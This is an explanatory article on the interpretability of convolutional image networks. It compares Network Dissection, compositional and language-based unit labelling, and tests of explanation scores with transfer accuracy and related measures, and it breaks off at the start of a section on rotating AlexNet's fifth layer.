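# Interpretability of convolutional visual representations, compared with transfer accuracy and other measures

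## What a convolutional representation is, and five ways to study it

A convolutional neural network is a computer model, used mostly for images, that passes a picture through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new grids of numbers from the grids before it. Training adjusts the weights in the layers until the last one gives the right output, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Nobody specifies what the layers in between should compute, and the values they come to compute are the network's internal representation of the picture. The representation's interpretability is how well people can understand what its parts respond to and do. Researchers also judge representations in other ways, most often by how useful they are for new tasks, and the results need not agree.

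### Filters, units and activation maps

AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, takes an image 227 pixels wide and 227 high, such as a photograph of a bedroom, with a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a block of weights 11 pixels wide, 11 high and three colours deep, or 363 weights in all. The network places a filter over the top left corner of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The result is large if the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The network repeats this calculation across and down the photograph, moving the filter four pixels at a time. With (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions in each direction, this produces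 a grid of 55 × 55 numbers, the filter's activation map for that photograph. If the weights are negative in the left half of the filter and positive in the right half, the map has high values where the picture goes from dark to bright from left to right, such as along one side of a window frame, and values near zero over a blank wall.

A unit is one channel of a layer, meaning one filter and the map it produces. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) use the word this way in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, but some authors count each position in the map as a separate unit. Because the same filter applies at every position, these separate units differ only in their location. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compares them to simple cells in the visual cortex, many of which respond to a line of the same orientation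 at different places on the retina.

Deeper layers work the same way, except that their filters take in the activation maps of the layer below instead of colours. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units, each with a map of only 13 × 13.

### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a unit at one position is the region of the picture that can affect its value there. In the first layer this is simply the 11 × 11 patch under the filter. For deeper layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width r from the width k of each layer's filter or pooling window and the stride s, the distance it moves at each step:

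r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

AlexNet's first pooling layer has windows three values wide, and neighbouring values in the map below lie four pixels apart in the picture. The layer therefore adds 2 × 4 = 8 pixels to the original 11, making 19. Continuing the sum through the later layers gives 163 pixels at conv5 and 195 of the picture's 227 at the pooling layer after it. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick and colleagues, 2013) also gives the figure of 195. For ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, Araujo and colleagues calculate 483 pixels, which is wider than the pictures it normally takes.

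A unit's theoretical receptive field contains every pixel that can affect it, but many of those pixels have little effect. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Luo and colleagues show that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of the field roughly along a bell curve, so the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues measured the effective region directly on networks with AlexNet's architecture. They covered a small patch of a picture at about 5,000 different places and recorded how much the unit's activation changed each time. Averaged over the pictures that activate a unit most, the region that mattered was around 70 pixels wide in the last pooling layer, compared with a theoretical 195. This matters for interpretability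 because identifying the object a unit responded to requires projecting a coarse map back on to the picture, and the theoretical field would often cover most of the scene.

### Units as axes

Each of the 169 positions in conv5 has 256 activations, one per unit. These form a vector, a point in a space with one axis per unit. Together, the vectors at all positions are the layer's representation of the picture. When researchers want a single vector for the whole picture, they average or sum each unit's activations across all positions, which gives one number per unit.

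A basis is a set of axes for describing such points, and the units are the layer's natural basis. A direction is any weighted combination of units. If two units have the activations 3 and 4 at some position, the direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 there, and the direction with weights 1 and 0 is the first unit. Rotating all 256 axes at once gives another basis, in which every axis is a mixture of the old units. This loses no information, because the reverse rotation recovers the original values. So it is not obvious that single units are the right parts to study, and much of the research on interpretability depends on whether they are.

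A feature is whatever a unit or direction responds to, whether or not people have a word for it. A concept is a visual category that people can name, such as red, striped, wheel, dog or kitchen.

### The usual networks and datasets

Most of the experiments use a handful of networks. AlexNet, with five convolutional layers and 60 million weights, is the oldest. VGG-16 (2014) has 13 convolutional layers, all with filters three pixels wide. GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1 and from the same year, runs filters of several widths side by side and has only 6.8 million weights. ResNet (2015) adds the input of each small group of layers to the group's output, a shortcut that made much deeper networks trainable. The number in names like ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 is the number of layers. The vision transformer (2020) is not convolutional. It cuts the picture into patches, typically 16 pixels wide,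 and each of its layers can combine information from all patches at once, so findings about it apply to convolutional networks only by analogy.

The version of ImageNet that nearly everyone uses has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly of objects. Places contains pictures of scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Its Places205 edition has 2.4 million pictures in 205 classes, and Places365 has 1.6 million in 365 classes. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, so training many networks on it takes little compute.

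### Five questions about a trained network

To test whether a representation transfers, an experimenter freezes the network, feeds it pictures from a different dataset, and trains a simple classifier on the activations of one layer. Transfer accuracy is the percentage of held-out pictures from the new dataset that this classifier labels correctly.

To test adversarial susceptibility, an experimenter searches for a small change to a picture, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network give a wrong answer. Some studies set a maximum size for the change and report the percentage of pictures that the network still classifies correctly. Others report the size of the smallest change that fools the network, measured as a distance in pixel values.

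Researchers can also test whether different networks learn the same units. They train one architecture several times from different random starting weights, run the same pictures through every copy, and look for pairs of units whose activations rise and fall together. They measure unit convergence as the correlation between matched units, or as the share of units whose correlation with their match exceeds a chosen threshold.

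Random-label training tests whether a network can fit meaningless labels. The experimenter assigns each training picture a label at random and trains the network as usual. No rule connects the pictures with their labels, so the network can succeed only by memorising them. The measure is the percentage of training pictures for which the network reproduces the assigned label. This tests an architecture and its training procedure. It tests a representation only if someone then examines the layers of the network that memorised the labels.

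The remaining question is whether people can understand the parts. The measure depends on how interpretability is defined. It may be the number of units that match a concept, the number of distinct concepts that match a unit, or the percentage of people's answers about a feature that are correct.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) draws this contrast. After reviewing earlier work on transfer, adversarial input, convergence between networks and random labels, it offers interpretability as another way to compare representations, "beyond their discriminative power". The shorter conference paper on the same method, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), calls interpretability "a different quality that must be measured separately", because two representations can support equal accuracy and still differ in how many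 of their units match a concept.

Only unit convergence and most measures of interpretability refer to single units. The other three measures, transfer accuracy, adversarial susceptibility and the fitting of random labels, would normally stay the same if someone rotated the axes of a layer and adjusted the next layer to compensate. This gives some reason to expect that interpretability could vary independently of those three, but it alone doesn't establish how much it does so in the networks that people actually train.

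### Two definitions of interpretability

Zhou and Bau's group define interpretability as "the degree of alignment with human-interpretable concepts". Their procedure, Network Dissection, compares the regions where a unit is strongly active with regions that human annotators have already outlined and labelled. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the regions share divided by the area they cover together. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still uses this threshold, but applies it to learned directions instead of single units.

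The other definition is how well people can predict or describe what a feature responds to. Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants pictures that strongly activate a unit and asked which of two new pictures would also strongly activate it. Zimmermann and colleagues call the share of correct choices the unit's interpretability score, where guessing would score 0.5. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defends measuring human judgement as a pragmatic approach, since interpretability is closely tied to it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a study of six vision transformers, instead asked people to click where they expected the feature in a new picture, or to describe it in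 their own words.

The human version came first. In the 2014 study of scene networks, Zhou and colleagues had online workers look at the 60 pictures that most activated a unit and write down what the pictures had in common. Researchers moved to labelled datasets because human evaluation does not scale to networks with thousands of units.

However, a unit can only match a concept that is in the dataset. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to the corner of a room. A person might easily learn to predict when such a unit will respond, but it scores badly because no annotator has outlined corners of rooms. A unit for the legs of wooden stools has a similar problem because it covers too little of any chair to overlap well with the label "chair".

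The opposite error is also possible. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that a threshold of 0.04 is surprisingly low. If the active region and the labelled region are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means that only about 8% of each overlaps the other, and a person who expected the unit to respond to that concept would be wrong most of the time. Zhou and colleagues point out that networks keep their relative order under other thresholds. This is a fair reason to trust comparisons between networks, but it does little to support the claim that a particular unit detects a particular concept.

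Bau and colleagues tested how often automatic labels agree with human judgement. They took the units of an AlexNet trained on Places205 for which human raters had accepted a description written by another person, and asked raters whether the automatic label also fitted. Raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human descriptions in the first layer, compared with 71% and 91% in conv5. Some of the mismatches are less serious than they sound. For one conv4 unit the method gave "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and both may describe the same pictures well enough. The gap in the first layer is less easily explained this way, and Bau and colleagues attribute it to a lack of suitable colour and texture labels.

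Colin and colleagues go further and say that Network Dissection conflates interpretability with alignment to concepts. Their own data test this only indirectly, because they did not compute IoU scores. They compared people's success at clicking with three other measures of how closely a model resembles humans. People tended to understand a model's features better when the model agreed more closely with people about broad similarities between objects (a rank correlation of 0.84 with success at clicking). Agreement about finer similarities, such as that between two species of butterfly, showed no significant relation, and neither did matching people's attention to parts of a picture (0.14). None of these results is very secure, because they come from only six models, all of them transformers.

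Both definitions leave out how the network uses a unit. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that a unit represents a concept. The unit must be active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating the unit must eliminate or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. A high IoU or a high rate of correct guesses is evidence only for the first condition.

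## Scoring units against labelled concepts

Network Dissection tests the first of Freiesleben's two conditions, that a unit should be active where the concept is present. Its labelled regions need not be related to the network's task. A network trained only to tell kitchens from bedrooms can still have a unit that is active on lamps.

### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues merged five image datasets into one, which they named Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". ADE supplies labels for scenes, objects and parts of objects. Pascal-Context adds more objects, Pascal-Part adds more parts, OpenSurfaces adds materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset adds textures such as "chequered". A program then gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

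The result covers 1,197 concepts in six categories. The counts by category are 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197, perhaps because some words occur in more than one category. Scene labels have 38 pictures each on average, object labels 491 and material labels 1,703, so a unit's score for a scene rests on much less evidence than its score for a material.

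Bau and colleagues reduced every label to an English word, merged synonyms, ignored words for position and dropped labels with fewer than ten pictures. A pixel can carry several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to whole pictures, while most others follow the outline of what they name.

### From an activation map to a score

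The experimenter runs all the Broden pictures through the trained network, with no further training, and records a unit's activation map for each. The next step is to pool all the values from all the maps and find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of positions:

P(a > T) = 0.005

Every unit gets its own threshold, so a unit with generally large activations has no advantage over one with small activations. In AlexNet's conv5, which has 169 positions per picture, 0.5% is slightly less than one position per picture on average. A unit that responds to something rare will have many positions above its threshold in a few pictures and none in most others.

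A conv5 map is much coarser than the picture, so the experimenter enlarges it to the size of the labelled regions by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest values in the map. The pixels at which the enlarged map reaches T form the unit's mask M for that picture. For a concept c, the labelled pixels form a second mask L. The score of unit k for concept c is

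IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

where the bars count pixels and both sums run over many pictures. Since the division comes last, a picture in which the concept is large weighs more than one in which it is small.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 12,000 pixels across all the pictures, the concept's mask covers 40,000, and the two overlap on 6,000. Together they cover 12,000 + 40,000 − 6,000 = 46,000 pixels, so the IoU is 6,000/46,000 ≈ 0.13, more than three times the cut-off of 0.04. Yet half of the unit's mask lies outside the concept, and the mask misses 85% of the concept.

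The experimenter repeats the calculation for every concept and gives the unit the label with the highest IoU. If that IoU exceeds 0.04, the unit is a concept detector. Bau and colleagues score a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of distinct concepts with at least one detector, so five units that detect dogs add only one to the score.

### How the size of a concept limits its score

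A unit's mask always covers about 0.5% of the pixels, so the size of a concept limits the IoU. If the concept is larger than the mask, the IoU is highest when the mask lies entirely inside it. The overlap is then the whole mask and the union is the whole concept, so the IoU is the mask's share of the pixels divided by the concept's share. This maximum is 0.005/0.05 = 0.10 for a concept that covers 5% of the pixels. For one that covers 12.5%, it is 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, which is the detection threshold, so no unit can count as a detector for anything larger. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels is also too small to have a detector, even if a unit's mask contains the whole concept.

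How strict the IoU cut-off of 0.04 is depends on the size of the concept. If the concept is the same size as the mask, only 8% of the mask has to lie inside it, which makes the cut-off look low. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, 42% of the mask has to lie inside it, and for one that covers 12.5%, all of it does. The objection that the cut-off is too low is therefore strong for small concepts and weak for large ones.

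Freiesleben also complains that even the best example units reach only about 0.30. Among the examples for Places365-trained networks on Bau and colleagues' project page, the best train unit in ResNet-152 scores 0.293 and the best dog unit 0.216, while the best house unit in VGG-16 scores 0.070. But a unit whose mask lay entirely within its concept would also score only 0.29 if the concept covered 1.7% of the pixels. IoU alone cannot distinguish such a unit from one that covers more of its concept but also often responds to other things.

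The ceilings need a correction, because the sums in the formula run only over pictures that have at least one label from the concept's category, while the threshold comes from all of Broden. The mask of a unit that is active mostly in pictures with texture labels will therefore cover more than 0.5% of their pixels. With 47 textures and an average of 140 pictures each, at most about 6,600 pictures have a texture label, out of at least 59,250 (the average number of pictures in which a colour appears). If all of a unit's strong activations fell in those 6,600 pictures, and the pictures were of similar size, its mask would cover at least 4.5% of their pixels.

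The correction makes no difference for colours, since every picture has colour labels. If eleven colours covered equal areas, each would cover 9% of the pixels, and a unit could score at most 0.055 for any of them. A colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels cannot have a detector, however closely a unit's response matches it.

### How often people accept the labels

To get human descriptions for the AlexNet comparison, Zhou and colleagues showed three people the image patches that activated a unit most strongly, and each person wrote a short phrase with a confidence rating. They kept the most common phrase or, if all three differed, the one with the highest confidence. Raters then saw 15 pictures with the active regions highlighted and judged one label at a time, without knowing whether a person or the program had produced it. The table gives the results for all five layers.

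| Layer | Units that people could name | Raters accepted the automatic label | Raters accepted the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 82% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 76% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 83% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 82% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 91% |

Both the automatic and the human labels do best in conv5. The gap between them falls from 45 percentage points in conv1 to 20 in conv2 and is again 20 in conv5, so most of the automatic labels' improvement relative to the human ones comes between conv1 and conv2.

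The type of concept matters about as much as the layer. In conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units and 90% of the human ones. For texture units, they accepted 39% of the automatic labels and 96% of the human ones. The automatic labels did slightly better for scene units, 86% against 81%, but there were only 21 such units, so the difference is a single unit.

The test leaves out every unit that people could not name, a quarter of conv5 and almost half of conv1, so it cannot show whether the program gives such units misleading labels. It is also lenient because raters saw only the 15 pictures that activated each unit most. If a unit responds only to dogs, "animal" fits all 15 pictures, and raters could not tell that the unit ignores cats and horses.

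### Depth, architecture and the size of a layer

In every architecture that Zhou and colleagues tested, later layers had more detectors for objects and scenes. Colours and textures dominated AlexNet's first two layers. We would expect this if deeper layers combine simple patterns into more complex ones, and it agrees with the human descriptions.

They compared the last convolutional layers of different networks and found the largest number of unique detectors in ResNet-152, followed by DenseNet-161 (a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of many earlier ones), VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They conclude that deeper architectures seem to be more interpretable. However, GoogLeNet ranks below VGG-16 despite having more layers, and the networks also differ in many respects besides depth.

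A network's count of unique detectors may depend partly on how many units the layer has. ResNet-152's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, VGG-16's has 512 and AlexNet's has 256. More units mean more chances that one of them matches a given concept, and Zhou and colleagues list this as a possible bias of their count. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG-16 ranked first instead.

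The ratio has the opposite bias, because it penalises a large layer for having several units for the same concept. Freiesleben points out that up to 37 units in ResNet match "airplane", while only about a quarter of Broden's 1,197 concepts match any unit. That quarter is around 300 concepts, equal to 15% of the number of units in the layer. Across the object classes in ResNet-152, the number of detectors for a class also had almost no correlation with how well they outlined it, as measured by their average IoU (r = 0.08).

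Zhou and colleagues also tested the effect of width directly. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, the ones after the last convolutional layer, and tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units. Accuracy on Places365 fell by only about half a percentage point, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector rose considerably. Tripling the intermediate convolutional layers as well produced more detectors in those layers too. Widening conv5 to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, more concepts may not help it classify scenes, or the extra units may respond to things that Broden has no labels for.

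Width alone can therefore greatly raise the count in an otherwise similar network, so the ranking of architectures is weak evidence about depth. Comparisons that keep the architecture fixed are safer.

### Training data and dropout

Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Among the networks on Bau and colleagues' project page, those trained on Places365 had the most, followed by Places205 and then ImageNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that because a scene consists of several objects, a network can recognise a kitchen more easily if it can pick out stoves and sinks, whereas an ImageNet network mostly has to name one object per picture. This is plausible, and the difference in layer size cannot account for the gap. Broden's vocabulary might partly account for it, because all of its scenes and many of its objects come from ADE, itself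 a collection of scenes, so the labels may better suit networks trained on scenes.

Supervision other than category labels can also produce object detectors. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to help caption photographs, and many object detectors appeared in its last convolutional layer. Networks trained without any human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

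Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Without dropout in the fully connected layers, an AlexNet trained on Places205 had more texture detectors in conv5 and fewer object detectors. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 50.0% to 49.2%. Repeating the training from different random weights hardly changed the number of detectors. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, reduced the number sharply.

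Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, in a run of 300,000 steps. Zhou and colleagues looked for a stage at which conv5 units detect textures or materials before objects, but did not find one. The labels of individual units did change, in one case from roads to cars and in another from roads to airplanes.

### Combining concepts

A unit may respond to something ordinary that the vocabulary has no single word for. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) allowed a label to combine several concepts from the same vocabulary with AND, OR and NOT. They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, with 1,105 concepts from the ADE part of Broden.

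Trying every formula would take far too long, so the search begins with the ten single concepts with the highest IoU. It extends each by one more concept in every permitted way, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats this up to a maximum length. Because it discards the rest at each step, it can miss the best formula, a problem that *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses.

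One unit has the single label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The score rises to 0.12 with a formula of three concepts and to 0.17 with one of ten. The ten-concept formula includes tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts but excludes football fields, so the unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general. The original label passed the cut-off, but anyone who trusted it would have misunderstood the unit.

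The mean IoU over the whole layer rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase is inevitable, because a search that can use more concepts has more ways to fit the same mask. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially. One could estimate how much of the gain is real by measuring how much formulas of up to ten concepts improve the fit to a meaningless mask.

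Mu and Andreas offer two kinds of evidence that the formulas capture something about the units. The network was more often right about pictures that activated units with a high IoU (r = 0.31), and this correlation grew with the length of the formulas. They also inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 (69%) responded to a meaningful combination and that the other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things.

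Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas whose words clearly belong together, such as several kinds of tower. Ten had formulas narrower than any single concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The remaining 28 had formulas that make sense only when one sees the pictures. For example, a unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, which nobody had labelled in Broden. The formula raises this unit's score, but a person still has to explain what the concepts share. People also have to judge whether a list of concepts is one idea or several, so the figure of 31% depends on who is judging.

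### Weaker activations

Network Dissection uses only the highest 0.5% of a unit's activations. Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the share from 0.25% to 4% in an AlexNet trained on Places205. They found fewer objects when the share was below 0.5%, and more units received general labels such as colours, textures and large regions when it was above. A unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses both best matched "brown" once the share was large enough.

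The ceiling on the IoU accounts for part of this. If the mask covers 4% of the pixels instead of 0.5%, the highest possible score for a concept that covers 12.5% rises from 0.04 to 0.32, so large concepts can be the best match when they could not be before. But the two units also do respond to brown things in general, and most strongly to horses or paintings. Zhou and colleagues prefer the strict threshold because it reveals these finer differences. That is reasonable for telling units apart, although "horse" then describes only the unit's strongest responses.

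La Rosa and colleagues object that later layers also receive the weaker activations. In preliminary experiments, they found that networks use several ranges of activation in their decisions. A layer that looks uninterpretable at the usual threshold could therefore be interpretable at lower activations, or the reverse.

La Rosa and colleagues instead group a unit's non-zero activations into clusters, for example five from weakest to strongest, and use the lowest and highest values in each cluster as the limits of a range. For each range, they build a mask of the positions whose activations fall within it and search for the logical formula with the highest IoU. With five clusters, a unit has five descriptions instead of one. A naive search with five ranges, formulas of three concepts and ten candidates per step takes at least 5 × 2 × 10 = 100 times as long as Network Dissection. To shorten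 the search, they first use the sizes and bounding boxes of the labelled regions to estimate the highest IoU that a formula could reach.

They also recommend reporting other measures alongside the IoU. Activation coverage is the share of the unit's mask that lies inside the concept, and detection accuracy is the share of the concept that lies inside the mask. For the unit in the worked example, these are 50% and 15%. Together, the two measures distinguish a unit that responds to only part of a concept from one that also responds to much else, which the IoU alone cannot do.

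### Names from outside the list

Logical formulas are still limited to words from Broden, whereas MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), generates its own phrase for each unit. It was trained on more than 50,000 human descriptions. According to *DeViL* (2023), each description covers the 15 images that most activated one unit, with everything except the active regions hidden.

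To name a new unit, MILAN combines two models trained on these descriptions. The first estimates how probable a phrase is given the unit's pictures, and the second how probable the phrase is in general. MILAN looks for a phrase that maximises

log p(phrase | pictures) − λ · log p(phrase)

The second term counts against phrases like "objects", which people could have written about almost any unit, and λ sets how much it counts.

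Some of MILAN's descriptions are close to what people wrote. For a unit in AlexNet's conv2, a person wrote "red colored objects" and MILAN produced "Orange and red objects". Others are less close, such as "Grass" for a conv5 unit that a person had described as "green animals and plants". MILAN's descriptions are also shorter than the human ones and use about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600 in the human ones. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for such descriptions, notes that MILAN needs a specially annotated dataset, which limits its use on other kinds of pictures.

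*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) needs no annotated regions. It relies on CLIP, a separate model that was trained on captioned pictures and can estimate how well any word fits any picture. The program compares the pictures that activate a unit with a list of words and picks the best match. The list can be much longer than Broden's, but somebody still has to choose it in advance.

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, let a language model propose new names and test each one on the unit itself. Their program begins with the 1,000 class names of ImageNet and measures how strongly the unit responds to 50 photographs of each class. It puts the five best names and five random ones on a scoreboard. Then it repeats four steps, ten times by default:

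1. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new name. If "strawberry" and "cherry" have high scores, it may suggest "red fruit".
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, makes five pictures of the proposed thing, with varying angles and lighting.
3. The network under study processes the five pictures.
4. The unit's average activation becomes the score of the new name, which joins the scoreboard.

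At the end, the language model summarises the three best names in a more general one, which the program tests in the same way. The program keeps the name with the highest score. For one unit, the first candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The loop then produced "weightlifting", which scored higher than both of them and the final summary, "table-based exercise".

The language model supplied the winning name for 25% of units on average, and a fixed list would have missed those names. For the other 75%, none of the model's proposals beat the ImageNet class names. The search can also fail when the starting list contains no relevant names, as it did for a feature that responds to graduation attire. For polysemantic units, the search may pursue one meaning and neglect the rest, though the scoreboard keeps a record of them.

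Zaigrajew and colleagues also checked some of the units' names by editing photographs. When they removed the volcano from one picture and the steam train from another, the units named after those objects almost stopped responding. Sometimes the edit leaves the object visible or introduces artefacts, in which case a failed test is only weak evidence that the name is wrong.

### Testing the names

All these methods need some way to tell a good name from a bad one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies two simple tests to 18 of the scores in use. In its example, a unit that responds to pets is shown six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and is active for the first three. If the score is the share of pictures activating the unit that fit the name, "pet" and "animal" both get 1. If it is the share of pictures fitting the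 name that activate the unit, "dog", "cat" and "pet" all get 1. IoU gives 1 only to the right name, "pet", while "dog" gets 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

In the missing labels test, Oikarinen and colleagues delete half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add labels to random pictures until the concept has twice as many, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. They count a score as passing if it falls for more than 90% of units in each test, both for real units and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

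IoU passes both tests, falling for 94% of the real units in the first and almost all of them in the second. The F1-score (a close relative of IoU), Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve also pass. The share of a unit's strongest pictures that fit the name fails the test with extra labels, where it fell for none of the units. Raters in the human check of Network Dissection in effect judged this share, so the acceptance rates of 37% to 71% do not penalise labels that are too general. The scores that fail do so mostly because of rare concepts. If only one picture in a thousand shows a concept, a mistake will barely change a score that gives equal credit for all the pictures without it.

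Passing is only a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose correct names they knew, mostly from the last layer of a classifier, where each unit stands for one class. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct unit-name pairs above incorrect ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, and the share of strongest pictures 0.67. They suggest that IoU does worse than correlation because it reduces every activation to on or off, and no single threshold suits all units. This supports the objection about weaker activations. However, training pushes each last-layer unit towards exactly one class, so the three scores may compare differently on units in the middle of a network.

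The tests also affect how to read LINE's results on the CoSy benchmark. CoSy generates pictures from a proposed name and compares the unit's response to them with its response to control pictures. Its main score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control picture does, so 0.5 is chance level. AUC in this form fails the missing labels test, so it can favour names that are too specific. LINE also uses the same image generator as CoSy. For both reasons, Zaigrajew and colleagues added a second measure, the correlation between a unit's activations on real photographs and another model's scores for how well the name fits each photograph.

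LINE was compared with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect. INVERT searches for logical formulas and selects them by AUC. Describe-and-Dissect uses one model to caption the active parts of pictures and a language model to summarise the captions. For each convolutional network, the table gives AUC first and correlation second, averaged over 100 units.

| Network and training set | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
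|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.057 | 0.90 / 0.041 | 0.85 / 0.047 | 0.77 / 0.044 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 / 0.051 | 0.89 / 0.029 | 0.80 / 0.020 | 0.85 / 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.081 | 0.87 / 0.033 | 0.88 / 0.048 | 0.85 / 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 / 0.036 | 0.89 / 0.024 | 0.84 / 0.016 | 0.84 / 0.057 |

LINE has the highest AUC on every network. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with a different image generator from the benchmark's, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. Describe-and-Dissect has a higher correlation, the measure that passes both tests, on the two networks trained on Places365. It also averages 0.058 across the four convolutional networks, against LINE's 0.056. LINE has the highest overall correlation in the paper only because that average includes two vision transformers, on which a bug in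 the original code affected Describe-and-Dissect.

All the correlations are also very small. Even at the highest, 0.081, the fit between name and photograph accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a unit's activation. Noise in the model that scores the fit must lower the correlations somewhat, and a name for a rare thing cannot predict how a unit's activation varies among the many photographs without that thing. But the names these methods produce describe what activates a unit most strongly, and they predict very little about its response to an ordinary photograph.

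## Checking that units are more interpretable than arbitrary directions

The methods described so far name single units, which makes sense only if units are better to name than other directions in the same layer. A layer with 256 units has infinitely many directions, and a program can compute an activation map and an IoU for any of them. If random directions matched concepts as often as units do, the detector count would still describe the layer, but there would be no reason to name units rather than other directions.

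Zhou and colleagues consider two hypotheses. The first is that interpretability belongs to the representation as a whole, so almost any direction would match some concept. The second is that such matches are unusual, and units have them because training settles on a special basis that puts different concepts on different units. Zhou and colleagues take the first as the default because Szegedy and colleagues argued for it in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues chose random directions, looked at the images with the highest values along each, and found these images as meaningful as the top images for single units. Zhou and colleagues quote them as finding "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of those units.

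### A rotation with two units

Suppose a layer has only a dog unit and a wheel unit. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a new axis A, equal to (dog + wheel)/√2, and a new axis B, equal to (wheel − dog)/√2. Suppose also that the network's next step computes a "car" score equal to twice the wheel activation minus the dog activation.

| Position shows | Dog unit | Wheel unit | Axis A | Axis B | Car score |
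|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | −2.83 | −4 |
| a wheel | 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8 |

Axis A has the same value for a dog as for a wheel, so its top pictures would be a mixture of the two. Axis B also combines both units, but its highest values still fall on wheels, and Network Dissection might well label it "wheel". A random rotation of 256 units mixes them much more, because every new axis combines all of them, with positive and negative weights typically around 1/16 in size.

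The car score survives the rotation if its weights rotate too. They become 0.71 for axis A and 2.12 for axis B, which gives 0.71 × 2.83 + 2.12 × 2.83 ≈ 8 for the wheel and 0.71 × 2.83 − 2.12 × 2.83 ≈ −4 for the dog, as before. This works for any rotation Q, any weights w and any activations x, because rotating two vectors together leaves their product unchanged:

(Qw) · (Qx) = w · x

A linear classifier can therefore make exactly the same decisions from axes that match concepts badly.

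### Rotating AlexNet's fifth layer

Bau and colleagues tested the two hypotheses on the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on Places205:

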